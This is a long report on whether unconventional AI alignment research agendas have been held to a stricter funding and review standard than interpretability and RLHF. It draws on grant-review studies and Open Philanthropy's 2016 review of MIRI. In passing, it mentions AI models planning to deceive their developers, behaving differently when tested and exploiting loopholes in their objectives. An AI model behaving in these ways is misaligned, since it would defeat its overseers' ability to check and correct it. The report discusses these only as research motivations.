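# Have unconventional AI alignment research agendas been held to a harder standard?

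## The research agendas and the complaint of unequal treatment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers want. Alignment researchers hope to solve it before AI systems become capable enough for a failure to be catastrophic. They disagree about what those systems will look like, and therefore about what to study. As a result, the field has several research agendas, each a set of problems and methods that a group pursues because it expects them to help make advanced AI safe. Interpretability, evaluations and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) have most of the money and staff, and the large AI companies work on all three. Agent foundations, shard theory, brain-like AGI safety and provable safety have far less. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work.) Some researchers complain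 that the smaller agendas have had to prove their relevance in ways that the larger ones have not. This report uses "mainstream" and "heterodox" to describe only an agenda's money, staff and laboratory support at a given date, not the quality of its work.

Much of the dispute involves a few institutions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began the agent foundations agenda. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has been the main philanthropic funder of technical safety research and reviewed MIRI's work in 2016 and 2017. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to its call for technical safety proposals, listed 21 research areas and warned applicants that some would face a high bar. The Alignment Forum is a website where researchers post technical work and argue about it in the comments,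 often in place of journal review.

### What each agenda studies

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what reasoning, goals and decisions are in an idealised agent. MIRI's early version drew mostly on logic and decision theory. Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott (2023), in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, use the name more broadly, for conceptual and formal work on agency and intelligent behaviour of any kind. One problem in the field is logical uncertainty, which concerns what probabilities a machine with limited time should give to mathematical claims it has not yet proved. If statement A implies statement B, probability theory requires that P(A) ≤ P(B), even if nobody has found the implication yet. A reasoner that obeyed this rule would have to give every mathematical theorem a probability of 1 at once, which no real computer can do.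 For example, a computer can store the full definition of pi without having any information about what the 10^100th digit is. The problem bears on safety because an AI that reasons about its own program, or about a successor it is designing, also has to assess mathematical claims it has not proved.

Shard theory is the hypothesis that training gives a system many context-dependent drives ("shards") instead of one goal. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed it from 2022 onwards, starting from how people come to value things. They think a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the system need not develop a drive for the reward itself. In practice, shard theorists need to predict which drives a given course of training will produce. Turner and colleagues studied a small case, a neural network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top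 right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A shard theorist wants to know what inside the network determines where it goes each time.

Brain-like AGI safety is Steven Byrnes's study of how to make an AI safe if it learns and is motivated the way the human brain is. His *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* describes the brain as a kind of reinforcement learner, a system that learns which actions bring reward. The cortex starts out knowing almost nothing and learns a model of the world. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate rewards, such as relief from pain or food when hungry, and Byrnes traces every human desire back to them, including compassion and the desire for justice. Programmers who built such an AI could write any reward function they wanted, but Byrnes says nobody knows which one would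 produce a system that is not indifferent to whether people live or die.

Provable safety, which its supporters also call guaranteed safe AI, covers research programmes that seek mathematical guarantees about an AI system's effects. The usual design combines a mathematical model of the part of the world the system acts in, a formal specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that, according to the model, the system's actions stay within the specification. If an AI controlled a machine that makes DNA to order, for example, researchers would have to turn "never make a dangerous pathogen" into a condition on sequences that a program can check. They would then have to give reasons to trust that the model of biology behind the condition matches real organisms.

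The mainstream agendas all work on systems that already exist. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a trained neural network's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and activations (the numbers it produces while running) to try to work out what computations it performs. A typical task is to find the internal activity that tracks whether a statement is true. Evaluations test what an AI system can do or tends to do, for example whether it can break into a computer network, or whether it behaves differently when it has signs that it is being tested. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second predicts they will prefer. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way, to those of a GPT-3 model more than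 a hundred times its size.

### Why researchers are asked for a theory of impact

Alignment researchers mostly cannot test their ideas the way medical researchers test a drug, by giving it to patients and counting how many recover, because the systems that worry them do not exist. Altair (2025) writes in *Agent foundations* that in his own field he cannot experiment on powerful agents, and that if he could build one, the danger would outweigh anything he learned. So funders and colleagues ask instead for a theory of impact, which is a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to lower risk from AI.

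A common argument for how interpretability could make AI safer has three steps. Researchers build tools that reveal what a model is computing, an auditor uses them to notice that a model is planning to deceive its developers, and the developers retrain the model or keep it off the market. Any of these steps can fail. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disputes the second in his essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*.

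MacDermott argues for agent foundations in three steps and says how contentious he thinks each one is. The first is that most accounts of how AI goes wrong involve agents pursuing goals we would rather they did not, which he thinks few people will dispute. The second is that existing mathematical theories of agency are of little use in understanding or preventing this, and he again expects little resistance. He expects people to doubt the third step, that better theories are within reach. His main reason for believing it is that few people have yet tried for long to develop them.

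How much such a chain has to establish depends on what one believes about today's systems. If methods that align current models will also align much more powerful ones, experiments on current models are direct evidence and the chain is short. If success on current models reveals nothing about their successors, an experimenter has to defend as long a chain as a theorist does. Most researchers' views fall somewhere between these positions, and much of the dispute over standards is a dispute about this question.

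A theory of impact is also easy to produce. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo argues that the future could go so many ways that a motivated person can nearly always find one in which their favourite project helps. Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, gives an example from OpenAI in 2021. John Schulman was leading a team there that was building WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web and the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Schulman defended it as an alignment project, arguing (as Ngo remembers it) that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined the work because of this argument.

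### The complaint and two rival accounts

The strongest version of the complaint begins with the claim that every agenda in the field is a bet on systems that nobody can examine yet. Nobody has shown that either a theorem about ideal agents or a map of the circuits in a present-day chatbot will make a superhuman system safe. Interpretability does yield papers, code and measurements on running models, which reviewers know how to judge. But these support the early steps of the argument, which concern current models, and do little for the last step, from those models to dangerous ones. On that step, theorists and experimenters are equally short of evidence. If colleagues hold this gap against theorists but overlook it in experimenters, they are applying two standards.

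A commenter under *A rocket interpretability analogy*, an essay critical of interpretability's dominance, makes a similar complaint. The commenter wonders how seriously interpretability researchers think about their impact model, and adds that they do not have to, because everyone can see that better interpretability would help a little in many scenarios. John Wentworth makes a related charge of "streetlighting", that researchers pick problems because they are easy. Altair says people ask him what experiments he plans to run, and some infer from his answer that his field is detached from reality. He thinks experiments suit other areas of safety because the questions there are different, and he does not himself allege a double standard.

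Ngo makes the harshest version of the charge. He argues that the standards for what counts as alignment research "have fallen dramatically over time" and that the field let AI companies label ordinary product development as safety work. His evidence is partly documents and partly his own memory of the two companies. He is also now enthusiastic about agent foundations, so he is not a neutral judge of which agendas were treated leniently.

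A rival account is that the heterodox agendas have earned the extra scrutiny. The fullest version in these exchanges is the top-voted comment under Altair's post, written by a self-described outsider to AI safety who has since removed their name. The commenter argues that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated piece of the world, vastly more look just as elegant and capture nothing, and that only observation can tell them apart. The commenter does not accept the absence of dangerous agents as an excuse, because humans already exist, as do language models that are somewhat intelligent, somewhat agent-like, and cheap for anyone to query. If a theory of agency tells us nothing about either, the commenter sees little reason to trust it about the first real AGI. Altair holds that current models do not show the phenomenon he is trying to understand, and that he lacks understanding,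 not data. He compares his work to Alan Turing's work on computability, which preceded the first general-purpose electronic computer. The crux is whether present-day models and people are instances of the thing the theory describes. If they are, asking for experiments is an ordinary scientific request, and it would be odd to exempt any agenda from it.

Another commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* makes a milder version of this argument. The commenter thinks interpretability is popular because people can take on a well-defined project, make progress and quickly find out whether it worked, whereas most of the directions that might help with aligning AGI offer none of this and are "utterly soul grinding to work on". The same commenter often argues that the field looks for answers where it is easiest to search, which would mean that tractability explains interpretability's popularity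 but does not fully justify it.

The other rival account is that mainstream work has been criticised as harshly as the theorists' work, or more so. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that he and his colleagues are used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, complained that many alignment researchers were doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models", which sounds like the usual case against agent foundations. But he added that most of the rest were doing vaguely related work and hoping it would turn out useful. Ngo's essay supports this account as well as the complaint of unequal treatment, because he accuses the people behind RLHF of having sped up the technology they feared, a graver charge against a research programme than irrelevance.

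The complaint may still hold even if mainstream work was often criticised, because a harsh essay harms a researcher less than a rejected grant does. An agenda can be a frequent target of public criticism and still keep its budget and jobs. Showing that mainstream work was criticised is much easier than showing that the criticism ever limited its resources.

### Which agendas counted as mainstream, and when

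In the field's early years, the positions were nearly reversed. MIRI's theoretical work was the leading approach in the small community that took alignment seriously, and machine-learning safety work was the newcomer. MIRI generally did not defend its research by tracing it to applications. Ngo cites a 2015 piece in which Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, described its guiding question as what we would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", and a 2018 dialogue in which Yudkowsky's stand-in repeatedly warns against drawing direct links from the research to its uses. Ngo's impression is that justifying research by its consequences started as a background consideration and became central as effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, gained influence in the field.

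The newcomers, whose side now runs the laboratories, first had to show that their work was relevant. Dario Amodei was lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which recast the subject as a list of problems in machine learning. Paul Christiano made much of the public case for working on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI that arrives without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. According to Ngo, Christiano's original essay had to answer the objections that nobody could do meaningful work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like, and that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible.

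By the early 2020s the burden of justification had shifted to theoretical work. In its first paper, on training a helpful and honest language assistant, Anthropic dismissed most earlier alignment work as narrow or else "rather speculative and theoretical", and said that where researchers could address a problem directly, "one needs a good excuse for not doing so". Byrnes felt the change in a smaller way. When he first published his series in early 2022, he scarcely needed to defend the claim that an AI will exploit loopholes in whatever target its designers set, since everyone in the field had seen it happen. Then chatbots appeared that mostly followed instructions sensibly, and he had to add a section explaining why their good behaviour would not carry over to the kind of system he studies. He notes that language models are officially outside his subject, but he keeps having to mention them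 in more places. By late 2023 Gietelink Oldenziel was asking whether the name "agent foundations" was cursed.

Until quite recently, most academics dismissed the whole field of alignment as "very fringe", David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Ngo recalls that DeepMind's AGI safety team had trouble recruiting around 2018 and hired mainly people without a conventional machine-learning background. An interpretability researcher in those years could be mainstream within alignment but heterodox within machine learning.

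Ngo has also proposed a definition of alignment research that would again change how agendas are classified. He rejects sorting research by its effects, because good research has effects in many directions (RLHF makes models more obedient and also more capable) and because researchers disagree about which effects are good. He instead classifies research by whether it concerns a system's worst or average behaviour, and by whether it aims to understand the system's cognition or only to describe its behaviour or make it work. Research counts as alignment to the degree that it is about the worst case and about cognition. On the resulting grid, agent foundations is in the corner that best fits the definition, mechanistic interpretability is next to it, and RLHF is in the engineering row. He concedes that the exact placements are subjective, and neither criterion depends on whether an agenda has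 produced results.

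## How to tell a double standard from a justified difference

Counting the hard questions each agenda has faced would not show whether unconventional agendas are held to a double standard. The questions differ in kind, some agendas naturally attract more of one kind than another, and a harder question is sometimes fair.

### Kinds of demand

Critics and funders make five kinds of demand of alignment researchers. A relevance demand is a request to show that the work, if it succeeded, would help make advanced AI safe. For example, a colleague might ask a mathematician who studies logical uncertainty how a solution would change what anybody builds. A tractability demand is a request to show that the researchers can succeed with the people and time they have. MacDermott expected readers to raise this one about agent foundations. A validity demand is a request to show that a result or measurement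 is what the researcher claims it is. If an interpretability researcher reports finding the internal activity that tracks deception, a reviewer may ask whether it tracks deception or only the vocabulary of stories about liars. Some critics ask about possible harm, as Ngo did about RLHF. Funders also ask for credentials, such as a doctorate, publications, or a senior researcher who will vouch for the applicant.

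Agendas attract different mixtures of criticism for reasons unrelated to favouritism. Anyone with the training can check a proof in agent foundations, and after that there is little left to dispute except whether the theorem matters. An interpretability paper makes empirical claims that may be false, so critics can also dispute its validity. We should therefore expect even fair critics to question theorists mostly about relevance, and to question experimenters a good deal about validity as well. A useful comparison has to look at the same kind of demand across agendas. If a funder asks agent foundations for a theory of impact, we need to know whether the same funder asked interpretability for one, and how good an answer it accepted.

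### The funding rule

A simple rule for an impartial funder helps to show when unequal demands are fair. Let p be the chance that a project succeeds. Let V be the value of success at the margin, meaning what it would add to the work other people are doing anyway. If all projects cost the same, the funder should pay for a project when

p × V ≥ λ

where λ is the bar, the expected value that the funder could get by spending the money on its next-best option. An impartial funder uses the same λ for every agenda.

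The five kinds of demand concern different parts of this rule. Relevance demands are about V. So are demands about possible harm, which lowers V and can make it negative. Tractability demands are about p, and credentials are indirect evidence about p. Validity demands are about how much a result should change the funder's estimate of p.

Suppose λ is 0.2 and success in either of two agendas is worth 1. The funder gives the first agenda a 10% chance of success and the second a 40% chance. The second passes, because 0.4 × 1 is more than 0.2. The first fails, and its researchers have to raise the funder's estimate to 20%. Under Bayes' rule, the funder multiplies its prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the agenda will succeed than if it will fail. Moving from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 20% (odds of 1 to 4) takes a ratio of (1/4) ÷ (1/9) =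 2.25. A preliminary result would be enough if agendas that will succeed produce one like it 45% of the time and agendas that will fail produce one 20% of the time. The funder is applying the same standard to both agendas, even though it asks only the first group for more evidence.

Now suppose that hardly anyone works on the first agenda, which makes success there worth three times as much as success on the second. The first agenda then needs only a 6.7% chance of success (0.2 ÷ 3), so its original 10% is enough. A funder who still insists on 20% is requiring an expected value of 0.6 from the first agenda but only 0.2 from the second. This is a double standard, although it looks even-handed because both agendas face the same 20% threshold.

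A funder can also set the same bar for every agenda but apply a double standard when weighing evidence. Suppose two agendas both start at 10%, and each produces a result with a likelihood ratio of 3. That result should raise each agenda's chance to 25%. If the funder treats the second agenda's result as though the ratio were 1.5, it estimates the chance at about 14% and turns the proposal down.

The rule depends on p and V, and funders rarely publish their estimates of either, although Daniel Dewey wrote down some of his credences when he assessed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy. A reviewer who dislikes mathematical work could set p at 2% and still follow the rule, so the estimates need reasons that an outsider can examine. The commenter under Altair's post gave one reason for a low p, which is that many elegant models capture nothing. On the other side, MacDermott argues that few people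 have yet worked on agent foundations for long. If he is right, the lack of success so far is weak evidence against the agenda, and an extra researcher may add more there than in a crowded field.

Economists draw a similar line between disliking a group and expecting less of it. Becker's Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), describes prejudice as a taste, such as a customer's preference not to deal with a Black car salesman. Statistical discrimination comes instead from beliefs, such as an employer's belief that members of some group are less productive. Becker noted that these beliefs can be self-fulfilling, because members of the group may respond by investing less in education and training, and so become less productive.

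The same thing could happen to a research agenda. If funders expect little from agent foundations, capable students will learn to train neural networks instead, the field will produce little, and the funders' low estimate will prove accurate. Under the funding rule, this is not a double standard, because the funders are judging each new proposal by its real chances. But they would be wrong to treat the thin record as independent evidence that the agenda was bad, because their own decisions helped produce it.

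### Isolated demands for rigor

Many people in this community call this sort of double standard an "isolated demand for rigor", a phrase from Scott Alexander's 2014 Slate Star Codex post *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*. Alexander imagines Heraclitus, the Greek philosopher who thought nobody could step in the same river twice, as a cattle thief in the Old West. When a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that nothing stays the same thing over time, so the cow no longer belongs to the rancher. But when he puts his takings in the bank, he expects to get them back. Alexander has no objection to the philosophy itself, only to Heraclitus applying it to other people's property and not his own.

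His scientific example is closer to grant review. A team of economists finds that minimum wages help the economy, with a p-value below 0.05, and a "Science Czar" tells them to come back with one below 0.01. They do, and he objects that their study was only correlational. They run a randomised trial across the countries of the world, and he worries about publication bias. Then another team looks at six restaurants in Ohio and finds a nonsignificant trend in the opposite direction, and the Czar declares the matter closed. Each of his demands on the first team is reasonable, so the double standard is visible only by comparison with how he treats the second.

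Alexander therefore advises checking whether a critic would apply the same argument to everything else. He doesn't object to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's doubts about IQ, because Shalizi is just as severe about everything. In alignment, this means looking for people who have judged more than one agenda. A critic who thinks nobody can say anything useful about superhuman systems is consistent if he dismisses both interpretability and agent foundations.

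Checking for consistency of this kind is a good way to find suspicious cases, but it cannot decide all of them. The Czar's two teams were studying the same question, so he had no excuse for weighing their evidence so differently. But two alignment agendas may differ in their chance of success or in what success would be worth, and then a fair critic will ask for more from one of them. In a similar case from Alexander's post, someone gets excited about a new study in which selenium cures cancer, although twenty earlier experiments found no effect. Doctors who want more from this study than from the first study of a new drug are not making an isolated demand, because the earlier failures have lowered p.

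### The outcome test

Researchers who study discrimination in lending and policing have the same difficulty, since they cannot directly observe the standard a decision-maker applies. They can compare approval rates, but a bank that approves fewer minority applicants may be prejudiced, or it may be responding to differences in creditworthiness that the researcher has not measured. For the same reason, agent foundations' small share of safety funding is weak evidence about the standard applied to it.

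Becker proposed testing for discrimination by comparing outcomes after the decision. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain his reasoning with loans in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably held minority applicants to a higher standard by lending only to the exceptionally reliable ones. Similarly, a funder that held heterodox work to a higher standard would refuse heterodox projects that were as good as some of the mainstream projects it accepted. The weakest heterodox project it funded would therefore be better than the weakest mainstream one.

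Researchers usually see averages, which can be misleading. Suppose that all successes are equally valuable, and that a funder requires a 30% chance of success from mainstream projects and a 40% chance from heterodox ones. It funds two mainstream projects, with chances of 90% and 30%, and two heterodox projects, each with a 40% chance. The average is 60% for the mainstream projects and 40% for the heterodox ones, so anyone comparing the averages would conclude that the funder had been lenient towards heterodox work. But it would have rejected a heterodox project with a 35% chance and accepted a mainstream one with the same chance. The 90% project raises the mainstream average, but it would have passed almost any bar, so it isn't evidence of where the bar was.

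Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu and colleagues show that it can also make it look as if there is discrimination when there is none. In their example, some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 75% chance, while for Black drivers the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers search anyone at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband. They find it in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. The outcome test would suggest that the officers search Black drivers on weaker grounds, although they apply the same 10% threshold to everyone.

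To avoid this problem, Simoiu and colleagues built a statistical model that jointly estimates the bar applied to each group and the spread of risk within it. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the ordinary outcome test can mislead in real data too. An important difference from grantmaking is that American police generally may not use a driver's race as evidence of guilt, even if it would make their searches more accurate. But a grantmaker may use an agenda's past results to judge a proposal's chances, and would break the funding rule by ignoring them.

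Nobody can run the outcome test properly in alignment, because the field has no equivalent of a repaid loan. Nobody knows, for example, whether a grant made in 2017 has lowered the risk from AI. Citations are a poor substitute, because interpretability researchers far outnumber agent foundations researchers and cite one another. Adoption by AI companies is no better, because companies adopt methods that suit the models they already have. There are also far too few grants to fit a statistical model like the one used in North Carolina.

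Comparing the weakest mainstream project a funder accepted with the strongest heterodox project it refused would show much more about its standards than looking at its best grants. In 2025, Open Philanthropy warned applicants that some of its research areas faced a high bar. This would be a double standard if it meant that Open Philanthropy wanted more expected value from those areas, but not if it meant that Open Philanthropy wanted more evidence because it thought their proposals were less likely to succeed.

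### Experiments on reviewers

The complaint about alignment research becomes more believable if reviewers in other sciences mark down unconventional work when nothing else differs. *A randomized controlled study of reviewer bias against an unconventional therapy* (Resch, Ernst and Garrow, 2000) came close to testing this. The researchers wrote two versions of a short report of an invented obesity trial, identical except for the treatment. They randomly assigned one version to each of 398 reviewers and got 141 usable assessments. The odds of a favourable rating were about three times as high for the orthodox version, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 8.25, so the effect could be anything from negligible to very large.

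According to Geoff Watts, who reported on the study for *Times Higher Education*, the orthodox treatment was the drug hydroxycitrate and the unconventional one was homeopathic sulphur. Garrow, who edited a nutrition journal, sent the paper out on the journal's notepaper, with fictitious authors at a fictitious institute in Vienna. Reviewers rated the paper's importance on a scale that started at "trivial even if true", and the homeopathic version did significantly worse. They also scored eight elements, including methodology and reliability, and none of these scores differed significantly between the two versions. The reviewers thought the homeopathic trial mattered less, though they had no particular complaint about its validity. Heterodox alignment researchers describe much the same experience.

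In *Biased Reviewers?*, a letter to *The Scientist*, Saul Green objected that the experimenters had not considered whether there was any rational reason to use the unconventional treatment. This is the argument from justified priors, and it has some force. Suppose a trial's result is 16 times as likely if a treatment works as if it does not. That result would raise a 30% prior probability that the treatment works to 87%, but a 1% prior to only 14%. A sensible reviewer who saw equally strong results for both should therefore believe that the drug works and still doubt that the sulphur does.

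Green's objection explains why reviewers might be harsher overall, but it does not fit very well with which scores they marked down. Reviewers who doubted the sulphur result should have rated it less reliable, and they did not do this to any detectable extent. They rated it less important, on a scale whose lowest point leaves aside whether the result is true, even though homeopathic sulphur that really suppressed appetite would be a much more surprising discovery than another drug that did. With only 141 forms, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in the reliability scores. Garrow himself was surprised that the gap in the overall ratings was so small, and thought a sound trial of an unconventional treatment would have a good chance of publication.

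Evidence about grants is more directly relevant to the alignment dispute. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran the first stage of a real grant competition for research on endocrine disease at an American medical school. They recruited 142 evaluators from the school's faculty and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluations. The evaluators, who did not know who had submitted the proposals or who else was scoring them, rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10.

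To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, then counted how many pairs of those keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. More novel proposals got lower scores, with an estimated drop of 2.67 points from the least to the most novel, compared with a standard deviation of 2.6 for all scores. This estimate comes from the 689 evaluator-proposal pairs for which they had enough information about the applicant, and it mostly reflects the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores.

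Boudreau and colleagues randomised who read each proposal, but they could not randomise how novel it was. They controlled for factors including the applicant's publications and citations, the topic and the proposal's length, but still could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. In terms of the funding rule, they found that evaluators judged p × V to be lower for novel proposals, but did not establish whether it was actually lower.

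The random assignment does support a different finding, that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored proposals roughly a point lower than the most distant ones did. The researchers think this is because experts notice more of a proposal's flaws. If reviewers in alignment behave the same way, interpretability specialists will criticize an interpretability proposal in more detail than they would a proposal about decision theory. Part of the harsh criticism that Potts reports could therefore come from reviewers' expertise rather than from hostility to interpretability.

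Other research on grants suggests that reviewers pay more attention to what might go wrong than to what might be gained. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, varied the risks and weaknesses in mock reviewers' comments and found that a proposal's risks predicted scores more strongly than its strengths did. Under the funding rule, halving a project's chance of success counts against it as much as halving the value of that success. A reviewer who gives more weight to risk will therefore prefer a project with p = 0.3 and V = 1 to one with p = 0.1 and V = 3, although their expected values are equal. The reviewer may apply this preference equally to every agenda, but it will most hurt those with the most long shots, and it can do them as much damage as open favouritism.

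Credentials may make this worse. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), a review of the literature on grant competitions, describes a study of the European Research Council that found a bias against applicants with a history of high-risk research. Most of the bias occurred in the first round, when panel members saw only a short project description and the applicant's CV. A researcher who had spent five years on a mathematical problem without publishing much would do badly in such a round, even if their next proposal were strong.

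### Finished papers and the opposite result

Journals seem to favor novel papers. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied submissions to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 journals in the physical sciences. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that authors rarely cite together. Papers in the most novel fifth were 5.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth, and the average acceptance rate was 32%. Outside reviewers showed no strong preference either way, but editors strongly favored novel papers. At *Cell*, editors accepted the most novel papers 18.1 points more often than the least novel ones, even when the reviewers had been equally enthusiastic.

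Using rejected papers mattered for the same reason that averages mislead in the outcome test. Earlier studies had looked only at published work and usually found that novel papers were cited more. That might be because scientists welcome novelty, or because journals reject all but the best novel papers, which would then be cited more because they had met a stricter standard. Teplitskiy and colleagues could only partly separate these explanations, because they were missing about half of the papers that *Cell* rejected, mostly because they could not find a later published version. They also found that the most conventional fifth of papers had an acceptance rate 19.9 points higher than the least conventional fifth. A paper could score highly on both novelty and conventionality by drawing on familiar literature and adding one unusual combination, and such papers generally did best.

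Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest an explanation for the contrast with grants, drawn from a theoretical model by Gross and Bergstrom. Scientists value results that change their minds, which must be results they doubted beforehand. A grant applicant with a surprising idea faces that doubt without results to overcome it, so even an unbiased reviewer will tend to favour a safer proposal. A finished paper includes the results, so the same reviewer, with the same tastes, may turn down an idea as a proposal but welcome it as a paper.

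### How far the findings carry over to alignment

None of these studies involved alignment reviewers, and the comparison with alignment is imperfect in several ways. An unorthodox agenda isn't necessarily novel. Agent foundations draws on decades of work in logic and decision theory, and early interpretability papers might well have scored higher for novelty on a count of unusual keyword pairs. The homeopathy experiment is closer in design, but reviewers have better grounds for a low prior about homeopathic sulphur than about agent foundations, because homeopathy has failed many trials and nobody has been able to test agent foundations in this way. Boudreau and colleagues also hid the applicants' names, which would be hard to do in a field where funders and researchers often know each other.

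Gross and Bergstrom's model probably carries over to alignment best, because it depends on when a reviewer sees the evidence and not on anything specific to medicine or physics. In one respect, alignment theorists are always in the position of grant applicants, because even a finished theorem does not give a sceptic the result he doubted. Interpretability researchers can settle at least some doubts with results on current models, so we should expect even unbiased reviewers to be somewhat harder on theory. Harsher treatment alone therefore cannot establish the complaint of a double standard, which concerns the last step, from current models to dangerous ones.

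A funder could test this directly by adapting the homeopathy experiment. Some projects fit more than one agenda. For example, a plan to work out what it would mean for a neural network to have a goal could be written up as agent foundations or as groundwork for interpretability. The funder could send each version to randomly chosen reviewers, keep the methods, budget and applicant the same, and ask for separate estimates of the chance of success (p) and the value of success (V). A gap in the scores would still need interpreting, but other people could argue about whether the reviewers' estimates were reasonable.

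Without such an experiment, the evidence has to come from what reviewers wrote and did. The best evidence of a double standard would be a person or institution that judged two agendas at about the same time, made the same kind of demand of both, and accepted an answer from one that was no better than the answer it rejected from the other, with no good reason to think that p or V differed. Two critics who each attack a different agenda are much weaker evidence, since each may be consistent. A reason that a critic gave before the decision is more convincing than one given afterward, because a clever person can almost always find a reason to think that a rejected project was unlikely to work.

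## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI compared with its other AI grants

Between August 2016 and October 2017, Open Philanthropy approved grants to MIRI, OpenAI and four university research projects, and published an explanation of each. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, worked on at least three of them. No other funder has given as full an account of how it judged several alignment agendas at about the same time.

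### How the 2016 review worked

MIRI's grant required by far the most explanation. Open Philanthropy had trouble assessing MIRI's research because it did not always fit an academic subfield, and few people were clearly qualified to judge it. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for a selection of results that favored work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another hire would add. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy.

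All five results belonged to "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD), the part of agent foundations that tries to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. One paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that installs a new version of itself only after checking that the new version is safe. This is difficult because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a general logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot simply prove that a successor using the same logic is safe. In Fallenstein and Kumar's solution, the program starts with assumptions strong enough for a certain number of rounds of checking, and each successor's assumptions are strong enough for one round fewer.

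The other four results were about logical uncertainty. One, the paper on "inductive coherence", gives an algorithm whose probabilities respect logical relationships, so the probabilities of two statements known to be mutually exclusive never add up to more than 1. Another, a paper on online learning, gives an algorithm that learns statistical patterns. After enough digits of pi, for example, it should treat a distant digit as equally likely to be a 3 or a 5. Soares (2016) wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that neither algorithm is very interesting alone, but that the simplest ways of getting the two properties seemed to be incompatible. MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction, the fifth result, which it had not yet written up.

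Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the other four results. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. As MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant, all four had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so the people judging agent foundations had just published a rival programme. It would have been hard to find better-qualified judges without such a tie, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

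Open Philanthropy also recruited eight outside academics, seven of them computer science professors and the other a graduate student. Dewey and Christiano heard the logical induction result in person and reviewed it themselves. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially how it was supposed to make advanced AI safer. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a day to discuss what they had learned.

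The academics and the advisers answered different questions. The academics had to say whether the work was new and technically sound, and how long a graduate student or a specialist would need to match it. The advisers had to judge its relevance by saying which obstacle to safe AI MIRI hoped to overcome, whether they thought the obstacle was real, whether another approach might deal with it better, and how the work could turn out to be irrelevant. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the questions and many of the answers.

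### What the reviewers concluded

The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial to reducing the risk from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That scenario looks far more plausible now than it did then. Open Philanthropy concluded that agent foundations had little potential compared with other research it might support, but called this conclusion particularly tentative. Some advisers thought versions of MIRI's research direction could be very valuable if someone pursued them effectively.

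The individual reviews were more mixed than this summary suggests. One adviser thought the Fallenstein and Kumar paper was "fairly typical" of safety research in how promising it was. They considered most work in the field speculative and useful only if AI developed in a particular way. They found MIRI's assumptions moderately less plausible than those behind some other work, but thought its case for relevance was significantly stronger if those assumptions held. The other adviser called the paper "less promising than usual", mainly because they thought future AI systems would probably reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems.

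Soares agreed that real systems would rely on rules of thumb, but did not think this solved the problem. He argued that rules approximating a method of reasoning that does not work will probably not work very well either. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a superhuman system without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He also gave basic research a better chance than the advisers did of changing which kind of AI came first. A reviewer who disagreed with him on both points could reasonably have given the same papers a low score for relevance.

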